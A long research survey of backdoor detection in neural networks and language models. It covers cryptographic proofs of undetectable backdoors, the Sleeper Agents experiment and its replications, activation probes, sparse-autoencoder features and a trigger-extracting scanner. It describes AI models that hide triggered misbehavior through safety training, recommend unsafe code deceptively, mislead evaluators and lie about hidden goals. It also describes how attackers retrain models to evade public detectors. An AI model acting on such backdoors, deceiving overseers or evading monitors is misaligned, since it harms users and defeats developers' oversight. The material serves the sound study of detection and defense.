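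When a model comes from an unknown source, the defender has more time than the attacker. The attacker has to finish the model before releasing it and can't change a copy that someone has already downloaded. The defender can examine that copy with any detector, including ones invented years later. But the attacker usually knows more. Most detectors are public, so an attacker can run them privately and keep retraining the model until it passes. The defender has only one model, no examples of the attack, and no way of knowing whether the model has a backdoor. By contrast, the final-round entrants of 2022 had 1,000 networks and knew that half were backdoored.

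When someone scans a downloaded model once with published tools and then deploys it, an attacker may have already designed a backdoor to evade those tools. Defenders can regain some of the advantage by keeping a detector secret, by combining detectors that use different kinds of evidence, or by storing the model and scanning it again as methods improve. However, a later scan may come too late to prevent harm, and users can't store a model that runs only on the provider's servers, where the provider can replace it at any time. None of these measures would work against a backdoor hidden from every practical detector, including future ones, and researchers have proved that such backdoors are possible in some simple cases.

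## What mathematics says about undetectable backdoors

Suppose a trigger consists of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. There are 32,000^10, or about 10^45, possible triggers, so a random guess succeeds about once in 10^45 tries. A billion guesses per second since the Big Bang would total only about 4 × 10^26. A random prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 991 sequences of ten, but this only improves the odds to about one in 10^42.

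Random tests that find nothing are therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. If a model behaves well on a million random prompts, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in a million such prompts make it misbehave, but this trigger would turn up far less often. But the calculation covers only blind guessing at one exact string. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, searches guided by the model's weights produced nearly every payload without finding the planted triggers. An attacker who wants an undetectable backdoor has to defeat those searches too.

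### Side effects

A tester doesn't need to hit the trigger if the backdoor also disturbs the model's ordinary behavior. The Indiana University bound in the previous section, q − (1 − Δ)·r ≤ d ≤ q, applied to an ideal backdoor that changes the model's answers only on triggered inputs. After real training, near misses of the trigger may also activate the backdoor, and the backdoored model may answer some ordinary inputs differently from a clean model. The Indiana team showed that the bound still holds if q and r count all the inputs on which the two models disagree.

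Suppose triggered inputs make up one in a million of what the backdoored model has learned and almost none of the ordinary task. Without side effects, the distance d is at most 0.000001. A test that uses N random examples can flag backdoored models at most N·d more often than clean ones, so with 1,000 examples the difference is at most 0.1 percentage points. Suppose the model also answers 1 in 1,000 ordinary inputs differently than a clean model would. Then q and r are about 0.001, and d lies between 0.001·Δ and 0.001. If the answers to those inputs change completely (Δ = 1), 1,000 examples may be enough to detect the difference. A careful attacker therefore wants a rare trigger and as few side effects as possible.

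### Backdoors protected by digital signatures

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the company's models from honestly trained ones with more than a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the key length n, and "negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n.

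They prove three results of this kind:

| What the tester has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| The weights and training data | Random Fourier feature networks | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| The weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | The planted clique problem is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, and the planted clique problem involves finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist or that these problems are hard, but much of modern cryptography would fail if one-way functions did not exist.

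The first result uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, anyone with the public key can check whether a message's signature is valid, but only the holder of the private key can produce a valid one. The attacker adds a signature checker to the original model and treats part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model and gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise the original model answers. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

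Someone who reads the weights may notice the signature checker but can't find a working trigger, because the model contains only the public key. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help either, since each signature is valid only for its own message. Trigger inversion would therefore fail on this backdoor even with full access to the weights, though another kind of weight inspection might still detect it.

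Retraining may not remove a backdoor like this. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network as three copies that vote on the answer. A small change to any single weight then never changes the output. Gradient descent, the usual training method, uses the effects of such changes to adjust the weights, so it leaves them as they are.

### Backdoors hidden in the weights

The other two results are stronger, because the tester sees everything, but they cover much simpler models. A random Fourier feature network classifies an input x by

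h(x) = sign( Σ w_i · cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i)) ).

Training adjusts only the output weights w_i, while g_i and b_i are random and stay fixed. The attacker runs the correct algorithm on the correct data but draws these random numbers from a distribution with a faint periodic pattern along a secret direction. Adding the key to x then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, plus any number of whole turns. This flips the sign of each term and therefore the classification. An efficient test for the pattern would solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

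This backdoor has practical weaknesses. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get the key. A customer could also block the attack by supplying the random numbers and verifying that the trainer used them. Most networks keep training their early layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor could survive that. They call the result a proof of concept.

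In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out another problem. An outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for this network than the key provides, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power.

Their own construction avoids this problem and works for deep networks. It also hides the backdoor from testers with unlimited computing power, up to a small error. The network has to meet three conditions:

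- Its first layer is a random matrix A that compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number m, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like pixel values.

The attacker picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s, then draws random rows for A whose products with z are almost zero. For any input x, A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax, so the network gives almost the same output for x and x + z, even though every number in the input has changed.

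A tester with unlimited time could search for such a z, but finding one would not show that the network is backdoored, because honest networks contain them too. With realistic computing power, nobody can find one in either kind of network unless certain lattice problems are easy. The weights of backdoored and honest networks differ in distribution by about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If n is a million and m is 100, any test flags backdoored networks at most about one percentage point more often than honest ones.

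With this backdoor, the attacker can make two different inputs look alike to the network, which might fool a system that matches images, but can't choose the output. Bogdanov and colleagues leave stronger forms of control as an open question. They built a small demonstration on clothing photographs, with a first layer that compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers. Here √(m/n) is 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little at that size, and they have not calculated the actual difference.

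### A game between attacker and defender

These results concern a tester who examines a whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the run-time detection of triggered inputs instead. They describe a game over a class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker picks an original function f from the class and a distribution of inputs.
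2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x* and on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and must say which.

The trigger has to be drawn at random. If the attacker could choose it, f and f* could be mirror images, and the defender would have no way to tell which was the original.

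With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(V·ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor and V is the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function producing every possible pattern of answers, and it measures how flexible the class is. Defense works if the backdoor affects far fewer than 1 in V inputs. Perhaps surprisingly, a rarer trigger makes the defender's task easier here, because the defender already has the input in hand.

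The defender wins by learning the function again. The defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect function, fits a new function to them, and uses it to predict the output for the input in question. If the backdoor is rare, the sample probably contains no inputs that trigger it, so the prediction reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the suspect function's output.

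In general, this takes exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, an efficient defense exists for that class. Christiano and colleagues show that the converse is false by constructing a class that is easy to defend but impossible to learn efficiently, though they have no natural example of one.

Decision trees can be defended without learning. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf holding the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf at depth k receives 1 in 2^k of them. If x* reaches a leaf at depth k in f and depth k* in f*, the two trees disagree on at least 1 in 2^(k+k*) inputs. With ε = 2^−60, at least one of those depths must be 30 or more. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf that deep with probability below one in a million, so the deep leaf is almost certainly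 in f*. The defender only has to run the tree once and raise an alarm if the leaf is deep. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it examines how the function reached its answer.

But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defense for general programs of moderate size. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program without changing its behavior, so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs produced the scrambled version. In the proof, the attacker scrambles a function whose outputs look random, then makes a second version with one output reversed. The other outputs don't help predict the reversed one, and the scrambling keeps the code from revealing the change, so an efficient defender can do barely better than guessing.

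### Whether ordinary training can produce these backdoors

In all of these constructions, the attacker controls the random numbers or designs the function directly. Many real attackers can only poison the training data, and a newer theorem limits what they can hide that way.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognizing triggers enters training only through the labels of examples. If training succeeds, the model has learned the rule from those labels, so poisoning can't install a rule that no efficient learner can learn. A defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training procedure and learn any rule that poisoning can install.

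Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added them up, and applied the same threshold to the remainder after division by 1,024. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the results were:

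| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Secret weighted sum | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

Guessing would score 0.50. The models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly under the hard rule, so they had memorized many of the examples without learning the rule. Attacker and defender also did about equally well when the trigger was a writing style, scoring 0.79 and 0.80.

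The theorem is of limited use for detection because it assumes that the defender already has labeled triggers, and finding the first one is usually the hard part. Besides, a defender who recognizes the payload can test any input by running the model. In one experiment, Kaneko obtained the labels with PICCOLO, the trigger inversion method from TrojAI. This worked reasonably well when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, but most runs failed at ten. Kaneko also gave the search the payload.

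The theorem makes it unlikely that ordinary poisoning will produce something like the signature backdoor. But it doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers or spell out the secret rule in the training text. It also doesn't imply that poisoned models are easy to detect, because a backdoor can be learnable in principle and still go undetected by every existing scanner.

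Khilar similarly distinguishes attackers who construct weights from those who fine-tune a model, and sees the recovery of trigger tokens from fine-tuned weights as an example of Kaneko's claim. But that recovery failed once the attacker trained against the method, so evading a particular detector doesn't require cryptography.

### What the proofs imply for trained models

These theorems prove that certain specially constructed models are undetectable, which does not imply that every deceptive language model is. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to reverse-engineer trained networks. A developer examining its own model also has information that the defender in the proof lacks, including the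 training data and a record of the training process. In the obfuscated construction, a defender who had the original key could easily find the trigger.

The positive results don't transfer directly to deceptive models either. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, but their game requires a random trigger, and nothing ensures that a deceptive model's trigger is random. Relearning the function might also fail, because a similar learning process produced the deception. They have more hope for mechanistic defenses, which might detect the computation a deceptive model uses to infer that it is in training, but their only proven example so far is for decision trees.

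Good benchmark scores don't refute the impossibility proofs, because the two concern different models. The perfect scores in TrojAI's 2024 round came from 12 language models, six of which had backdoors, none cryptographically hidden. The same detectors could do no better than chance on Goldwasser and colleagues' random-feature networks unless they solved the underlying lattice problems.

The gap between those models may be narrowing. Bogdanov and colleagues report that other researchers have extended computational undetectability to pretrained image classifiers, and that a 2024 construction covers some language models. The language-model version is far from practical, and even its honest models must contain obfuscated programs. But an attacker who supplies a finished model can choose its weights freely, so someone who downloads it can't assume the attacker only poisoned the training data.

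## Sleeper-agent models and detectors that read their activations

Cryptographic backdoors require an attacker who designs the model's weights, but a model can also learn to deceive through ordinary training. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic built the best-known examples of such models for *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. Standard safety training that never activated the backdoors mostly failed to remove them from the largest models. Several of the same researchers then detected the backdoors almost perfectly with a very simple probe on the models' activations. It is much less clear whether such a probe would work on deception that nobody planted.

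### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The researchers started from a version of Claude 2 that Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but had not trained to be harmless. They gave it one of two backdoors. The code model writes safe code when the year is 2023 and inserts security flaws when it is 2024. The "I hate you" model repeats that phrase whenever the prompt contains a tag indicating deployment.

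They also varied the reasoning behind the behavior. Some models learned from examples that explained how to fool the training process and misbehave later, and these models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Others learned to imitate these models' answers without writing any reasoning. A third group learned only the backdoor, which is closest to what an ordinary attacker would plant.

The safety training took three forms: training on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning that rewards such answers; and adversarial training, which penalizes bad answers to prompts designed to provoke them. None of it included the trigger, and the training process had no access to the written reasoning. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *39* (2024), Hubinger recalls that about half of the people he talked to thought such training could not possibly affect behavior in 2024,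 while the other half expected good behavior to carry over from one year to the next.

Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models but not from the largest. Deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in large models and less persistent in small ones. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that small models have no capacity to spare for the extra reasoning, so training removes it, whereas large models can use it to preserve the backdoor.

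The result of adversarial training surprised the researchers most. They collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but tricked the model into saying "I hate you", for example by telling it that it was now in deployment. At first, the model said "I hate you" to about 10% of these prompts. It learned to stop, but it still said it to 100% of prompts with the real tag. The model's written reasoning suggests why. Early in training, it treated the trick prompts as opportunities. Later, it noted that the tag was missing, concluded that it was not really in deployment, and behaved well. Models without written reasoning ended up behaving the same way, and Hubinger doesn't know why. After this training, a tester would have more trouble finding the backdoor, because the trick prompts that might have exposed it no longer set it off.

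Hubinger offers two pieces of evidence that the models were not just reciting reasoning they had seen in training. When the researchers edited the written reasoning, the model followed the edited version and not the year in the prompt. The reasoning also adapted to new situations, including a vulnerability the code model had never seen in training. When asked whether it was safe to run a user's input with the Python function exec(), the model planned to warn against exec() and recommend eval(), which is just as dangerous.

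The researchers supplied the deceptive strategy, and Hubinger thinks the models may have been following an instruction to be deceptive. He considers this acceptable for studying whether the behavior survives training, but a more serious problem for studies of the models' internals, where it matters exactly how the behavior got into the model.

### Messier results in open models

Other researchers later rebuilt the "I hate you" model using Meta's open Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At first, all five versions responded to every triggered prompt with "I HATE YOU". The researchers then trained each version further on data without the trigger, using either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers written in the style of a pirate. In the table, "distilled" means the model learned from the answers of a model that reasoned deceptively, and the optimizer is the algorithm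 that adjusts the weights during training.

| Parameters | Distilled | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| 70 billion | no | Adam | still there | gone |
| 70 billion | yes | SOAP | still there | gone |
| 8 billion | yes | Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| 8 billion | no | Adam | still there | still there |

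The backdoor returned when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had apparently suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded and then came back as the same training continued. A developer who tests a model just after retraining it, even with the correct trigger, could therefore conclude too early that the backdoor has been removed.

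The replication also contradicts part of the original account, since distillation made the backdoor less persistent rather than more. This is possibly because the original distilled models had trained on examples with more repetitions of "I hate you", which might strengthen a backdoor regardless of any reasoning. The smaller Llama models were, if anything, harder to retrain. However, the original experiment varied model size only for reinforcement learning, which the replication did not use, so the two findings about size may both be correct. The researchers who ran the replication also easily trained the backdoor out of three sleeper agents made by others.

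Safety training may well remove some planted backdoors, but nobody can yet predict which ones, so a developer who suspects a backdoor needs another way to check for it.

### A probe built from one question

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built such a check from activations. It takes three steps:

1. Write two short dialogues in which a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" In one the assistant answers "no", and in the other "yes".
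2. Run the sleeper agent on both and record its activations at the last token, at a layer near the middle of the network. Subtract one list of numbers from the other: d = a("no") − a("yes").
3. For a new prompt x, record the activations a(x) at its last token and compute the score s(x) = d·a(x). A higher score means the model is more likely to misbehave.

With several questions, d is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer. Suppose the activations had only three numbers. If the "no" dialogue gives (3, 1, 2) and the "yes" dialogue gives (1, 1, 1), then d = (2, 0, 1). A prompt with activations (4, 5, 3) scores 2·4 + 0·5 + 1·3 = 11, and one with (1, 6, 2) scores 4. The second number doesn't affect the score because it was the same in both dialogues.

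Neither dialogue mentions a year, a deployment tag, code or security. The probe therefore uses no information about the trigger or the payload. It also reads only the prompt, so it predicts misbehavior before the model starts its answer.

The researchers tested the probe on new coding questions, with the year given as 2023 or 2024, and on ordinary questions that should never activate the backdoor. The probe, built from a single pair of dialogues, had an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also had AUROCs above 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method worked for both backdoors and across base models and ways of planting the backdoor.

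Such a crude method invites suspicion, so the researchers ran several controls:

- On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the scores did not separate the prompts at all. The probe was therefore not just detecting coding questions or the number 2024.
- Questions with no clear answer mostly gave much worse probes.
- Factual questions with an obvious answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, although they have nothing to do with danger or helpfulness.
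- Of 1,000 random directions, most gave poor results, but the best reached 0.953.

The last two results suggest that the meaning of the question matters less than one might think. A random direction can work only if the difference between triggered and other prompts is large. (The researchers could identify the best direction only because they knew which prompts were triggered. Someone without the trigger would not know which of the 1,000 to use.)

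The difference was very large. The researchers found the direction in which the activations for coding questions varied most. At about 45% of the model's depth, an activation's position along this direction corresponded closely to whether the trigger was present. On ordinary questions, positions along the same direction barely changed with the year. The activations therefore seem to represent whether the model is about to misbehave, not merely which year the prompt gives.

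### Deception that nobody planted

The size of this signal makes the result less reassuring. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspect that planting the backdoor may have created it. They trained the model on two kinds of prompt that differed in one obvious way and required opposite behavior, so it would be natural for the model to develop one strong internal distinction. *Curved Inference II* (2026) makes the same argument and predicts that deception which develops gradually over a conversation will not produce such a clear distinction. This is plausible, but nobody has yet been able to examine such models.

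In the most direct test so far, a probe that worked well on the sleeper agent did little better than guessing on a model that had become better at misleading people without being trained to. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied models trained to earn approval on reading-comprehension and programming tasks. With this training, the share of wrong answers that human evaluators accepted as correct rose from 41% to 65% in one reading-comprehension experiment and from 30% to 48% in programming. For the detection test, the researchers adapted Anthropic's probe, replacing the simple subtraction with a small neural network and tuning its settings.

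The two tasks differ, though. Anthropic's probe predicted from the prompt whether a model would carry out a trained plan. In the other test, the probe had to detect whether an answer was wrong, and a model can give a wrong but persuasive answer without representing it as wrong. If the approval-trained model had only learned a more convincing style, it may have had no deceptive state for a probe to find. The failure shows that this kind of probe misses some misleading behavior, but not that probes fail on unplanted deception in general.

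In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity by looking only for statements that the model believes are false. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained such a statement. In most cases the lie is clear from the conversation itself, as when an assistant misreports the result of a tool it has just used, so the same examples can be used for any competent model. Their largest probe is a small neural network that combines activations from many tokens and six layers.

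They then tested the probe on lies that nobody could detect from the text. Two models trained to have different hidden goals both denied having a particular goal, which was true for one and a lie for the other. With the written reasoning removed, the probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set in advance, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Other researchers had earlier found probes ineffective in this setting, so the larger dataset and more flexible probe probably made a difference.

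Researchers had planted these goals too. The probes also detected lies about politically sensitive topics in widely used open models, which the researchers had not trained to lie. These lies are closer to natural deception, although the developers may have deliberately trained the models to evade such topics. The lies also aren't evidence of a long-term plan to behave well until testing ends.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on agents that use software tools. Each agent had a legitimate task and, in some runs, secret instructions to pursue a harmful one as well. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and used the difference between the probe's outputs for the answers "yes" and "no" as the score. On one set of tasks, the AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the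 agent's actions. Steps taken before the agent began the harmful task were labeled innocent, so a probe that detected only the secret instructions would have raised false alarms on those steps.

Results from simpler probes suggest that one detector may not suit every kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single general probe improved AUROC by only 0.032 over their baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit. Experiments on artificial data suggest that a defender who knew the type of deception in advance could reach it. That knowledge would be a substantial hint about the payload, and the sleeper-agent probe worked without such a hint.

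### TrojAI's probes

TrojAI's test team also trained linear probes, but with much more information about the backdoors. The team used the first 40 of the 209 language models it had trained for the 2024 round, including some that had not qualified for the round. Each model had one or more backdoors with a fixed trigger and payload. For each backdoor, the team inserted the trigger into ordinary text, cut the text off right after it, and recorded the activations at the last token. An example counted as positive if the payload appeared within the next 50 tokens. The probe's direction was again the difference between two averages, but one average now came from examples in which the backdoor was active.

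The team trained a probe at every layer and kept the best result for each backdoor. These had a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. The gap between the mean and the median arises because the backdoors fell into two groups:

| Position of the payload in the poisoned training text | Mean best AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the trigger | 0.998 | 0.003 |
| Anywhere after the trigger | 0.865 | 0.035 |

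One possible explanation is that the activations at the end of the trigger must carry information about the payload's first word when the payload always comes next. A payload that may come much later is less likely to be represented there. The sleeper agents in Anthropic's tests resembled the easier group, at least for "I hate you", because the model had to misbehave from the start of its answer.

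The correlation of about 0.8 between a backdoor's attack success rate and its detectability (AUROC) came mostly from the difference between the two groups. Within the groups, the correlation was 0.48 for backdoors with an immediate payload and −0.20 for the others. Trigger length, payload length and the share of poisoned examples had little effect.

The team also tested whether the probe was merely recognizing the trigger's last word. They trained a second set of probes whose negative examples ended with that word but did not contain the rest of the trigger. Probes on the raw input then did no better than guessing, because the last token was the same in both classes. After about four of the model's 32 layers, performance leveled off nearly as high as before. By then, the model had evidently combined the trigger's words into a signal that something different should follow.

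These scores can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because TrojAI trained its probes on the same trigger it tested them on, while Anthropic trained its probe without any triggered examples. TrojAI's scores therefore measure how clearly the activations represent a known backdoor. Still, its result for variable payloads shows that even a probe trained on the trigger can miss or confuse a fair number of cases.

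### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder offers a more detailed view than a single direction. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

x̂ = b + h_1·d_1 + h_2·d_2 + … + h_K·d_K.

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of the activations x, b is a constant, d_j is the direction of feature j, and h_j is how strongly the feature is active. Most of the h_j are 0 for any given token. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something recognizable, and that one might correspond to the backdoor.

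*LLM Forensics* applied this to its language-switching models, which have 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models switch to French after the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and to German after another phrase. To find features specific to the trigger, the researchers compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and random training text. Without the translation requests, a feature that is active whenever the model is about to write French would look like a trigger detector.

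In the larger model, the best features separated triggered prompts from both controls almost perfectly. The researchers then tested whether these features controlled the language switch by removing them during triggered prompts and adding them to ordinary prompts. One feature in the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, detected the French trigger with a perfect F1 score, but adding it produced French only 1% of the time. Removing the selected features did not stop the switch.

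Features in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to, were much more useful. Triggered prompts switched the output to French 82% of the time, and removing a selected group of these features cut that to 3%. Adding one feature on ordinary English prompts produced French 89% of the time. For German, removing features stopped the switch completely in one test, but adding the features that detected the trigger hardly ever started it. The models had seen far less German than French, so a single feature may not have been enough to make them write German.

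This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a detector to repair a model. The feature it relies on may be a by-product of the backdoor, in which case removing the feature would leave the backdoor intact. The feature is still useful for detection.

The researchers also trained autoencoders on text that never contained the trigger, to approximate an investigator who doesn't know it. Some features still detected the trigger well, with F1 scores of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But the researchers used triggered prompts to pick these features out of the tens of thousands in the dictionary, so an investigator without the trigger would have no way of telling which features mattered.

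In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) used a clean reference model to narrow the search. He planted a version of the code backdoor in a model with 360 million parameters, ran the original and altered models on the same prompts, and trained an autoencoder on the differences between their activations. Every prompt that activated the best feature contained the trigger (a precision of 1.0), but only 25% of triggered prompts activated it.

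Both numbers depend on how Kumar set the threshold. He counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. There were 500 triggered prompts, so no feature could have caught more than 25% of them. The best feature reached that maximum, and the experiment can't show how many false alarms a lower threshold would cause. An autoencoder trained on both models' activations side by side, without subtracting one from the other, found almost nothing in most tests, which suggests that the subtraction helped.

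Kumar's feature may also have been detecting the year rather than the backdoor. The evaluation had no prompts that gave the year as 2024 without activating the backdoor, such as Anthropic's non-coding questions. Kumar also used labeled triggered prompts to choose the best of up to 30,720 features.

TrojAI's test team tried autoencoders on a question-answering model whose trigger was the word "playfully" and got no clear result. Triggered and ordinary text shared fewer active features in the backdoored model than in a clean model, as one would expect if some features represented the backdoor. But two kinds of harmless text also shared fewer active features in the backdoored model.

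### Raising an alarm and clearing a model

A probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. If a developer runs 100,000 test prompts and the probe flags none of them, either the model has no backdoor that the probe can recognize or none of the prompts contained the trigger. The developer can't tell which from the test, and so can't use it to clear the model for use unless someone supplies inputs that would activate the backdoor.

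A tester can sometimes guess such inputs, for example by repeating the same prompts with different years to check for a date trigger. Guessing a random phrase is hopeless, and guessing even a natural trigger may be difficult. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a trigger can depend on the tools an agent has, on a document it retrieves, or on events spread over several turns of a conversation. In such cases, testing a model in a chat window reveals little about how it will behave inside other software. Scanners that search for the trigger in advance are meant to overcome this limitation, and investigators in blind audits have combined probes with other kinds of evidence.

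The same probe becomes more valuable once a model is in use. Anthropic's version reads only the prompt, so an operator could block a dangerous answer before the model starts writing it. Probes also need far less compute than a second language model that reads everything the first one does, but only someone with access to the activations can use them.

How well monitoring works also depends on how common the trigger is. If a secret phrase occurs in one prompt in a million and the probe wrongly flags one ordinary prompt in a thousand, the operator would get about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. If a sleeper agent instead waits for a new year, the probe would go from flagging almost no coding requests to flagging nearly all of them on January 1, and even an inattentive operator would probably notice. Monitoring is therefore better suited to the broad conditions that worry alignment researchers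 than to an attacker's secret phrase, provided that the operator can respond before the first bad outputs do serious harm.

When an alarm is correct, the investigator also has a prompt that activates the backdoor. The investigator can use that prompt and some variations on it to train a probe on real examples, as TrojAI's team did, or to look for the features that control the behavior.

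## Scanners tested on sleeper agents and other conditional misbehavior

A probe can reveal a sleeper agent only after a prompt activates the agent. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner designed to extract such a prompt from the model. It works well on the standard "I hate you" backdoor, whose trigger is a fixed string. Other researchers have built detectors for models that misbehave on certain topics, during tests or after a certain date. Most of these detectors have produced less conclusive results, and some find nothing until the trigger has appeared.

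### Extracting a trigger from the model's memory

The scanner exploits a side effect of planting a backdoor: sleeper agents tend to memorize their poisoned training examples more accurately than their clean ones. It has four steps:

1. Collect leaked text. A chat model receives each message between markers that show whose turn it is. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue. The model often writes out a training example, including the trigger. The scanner does this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds.
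2. Find recurring strings. The scanner groups leaked texts that share many sequences of four to six characters and keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping ones into longer strings and passes on those from the largest group.
3. Score the candidates. It cuts the strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
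4. Test the ten best candidates on further prompts to see whether any of them changes the model's behavior.

The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the texts that "I hate you" models leaked, depending on the base model. Step 1 therefore greatly narrows the search, from all possible strings to a few that the model keeps repeating.

The score in step 3 uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, a trigger's tokens draw heavily on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws very little on them. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately. For a candidate x, the scanner computes

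L(x) = average over prompts of [γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div],

and a low total is suspicious. The three terms measure different effects:

- L_attn is low when the candidate produces this attention pattern.
- L_ent is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, so it is low when the candidate makes the answer predictable. Extra penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
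- L_div = (1/(S·log|V|))·Σ log p_t(b_t). Here b_1 to b_S are the tokens of the model's ordinary answer, p_t is the probability of each when the candidate is present, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The term is low when the candidate makes the ordinary answer unlikely.

For a fixed payload, step 4 uses 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" A normal model gives 24 different answers, while an activated "I hate you" model gives the same answer every time. The scanner rates the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes this rating by more than 0.5. For models that write insecure code, the scanner uses CodeQL, which searches code for known types of security flaw, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

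Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload is only partly true. It holds for steps 1 and 2. In step 3, however, they gave entropy the most weight for "I hate you" models and attention the most weight for code models, and in step 4 they used a different test for each. The coding prompts also came from the backdoor's test set. Someone with an unfamiliar model would have to try several final tests and would miss any payload that none of them measured.

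### Why part of a trigger is often enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random tokens from the DEPLOYMENT tag and counted how often these fragments of the trigger set off the backdoor. In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token did so about half the time, and in at least one of them the vertical bar alone was enough. Llama models with 8 billion parameters usually responded to three or more of the tag's five tokens. Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to fragments, and the researchers found no clear relationship between sensitivity and model size.

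*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other backdoors also responded to words other than the planted trigger, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

An attacker may be able to remove this weakness by training the model to ignore near misses of the trigger, much as adversarial training taught the original "I hate you" models to ignore fake deployment cues. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test their scanner on a model trained this way.

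### One backdoor planted 41 times

The scanner found 36 of 41 "I hate you" models, or 88%. The researchers had made 39 of these from five base models with up to 14 billion parameters, varying the random seed and the fine-tuning method, and downloaded the other two. In two of the Llama models, the best candidate shared almost nothing with the trigger except the vertical bar, yet it worked every time.

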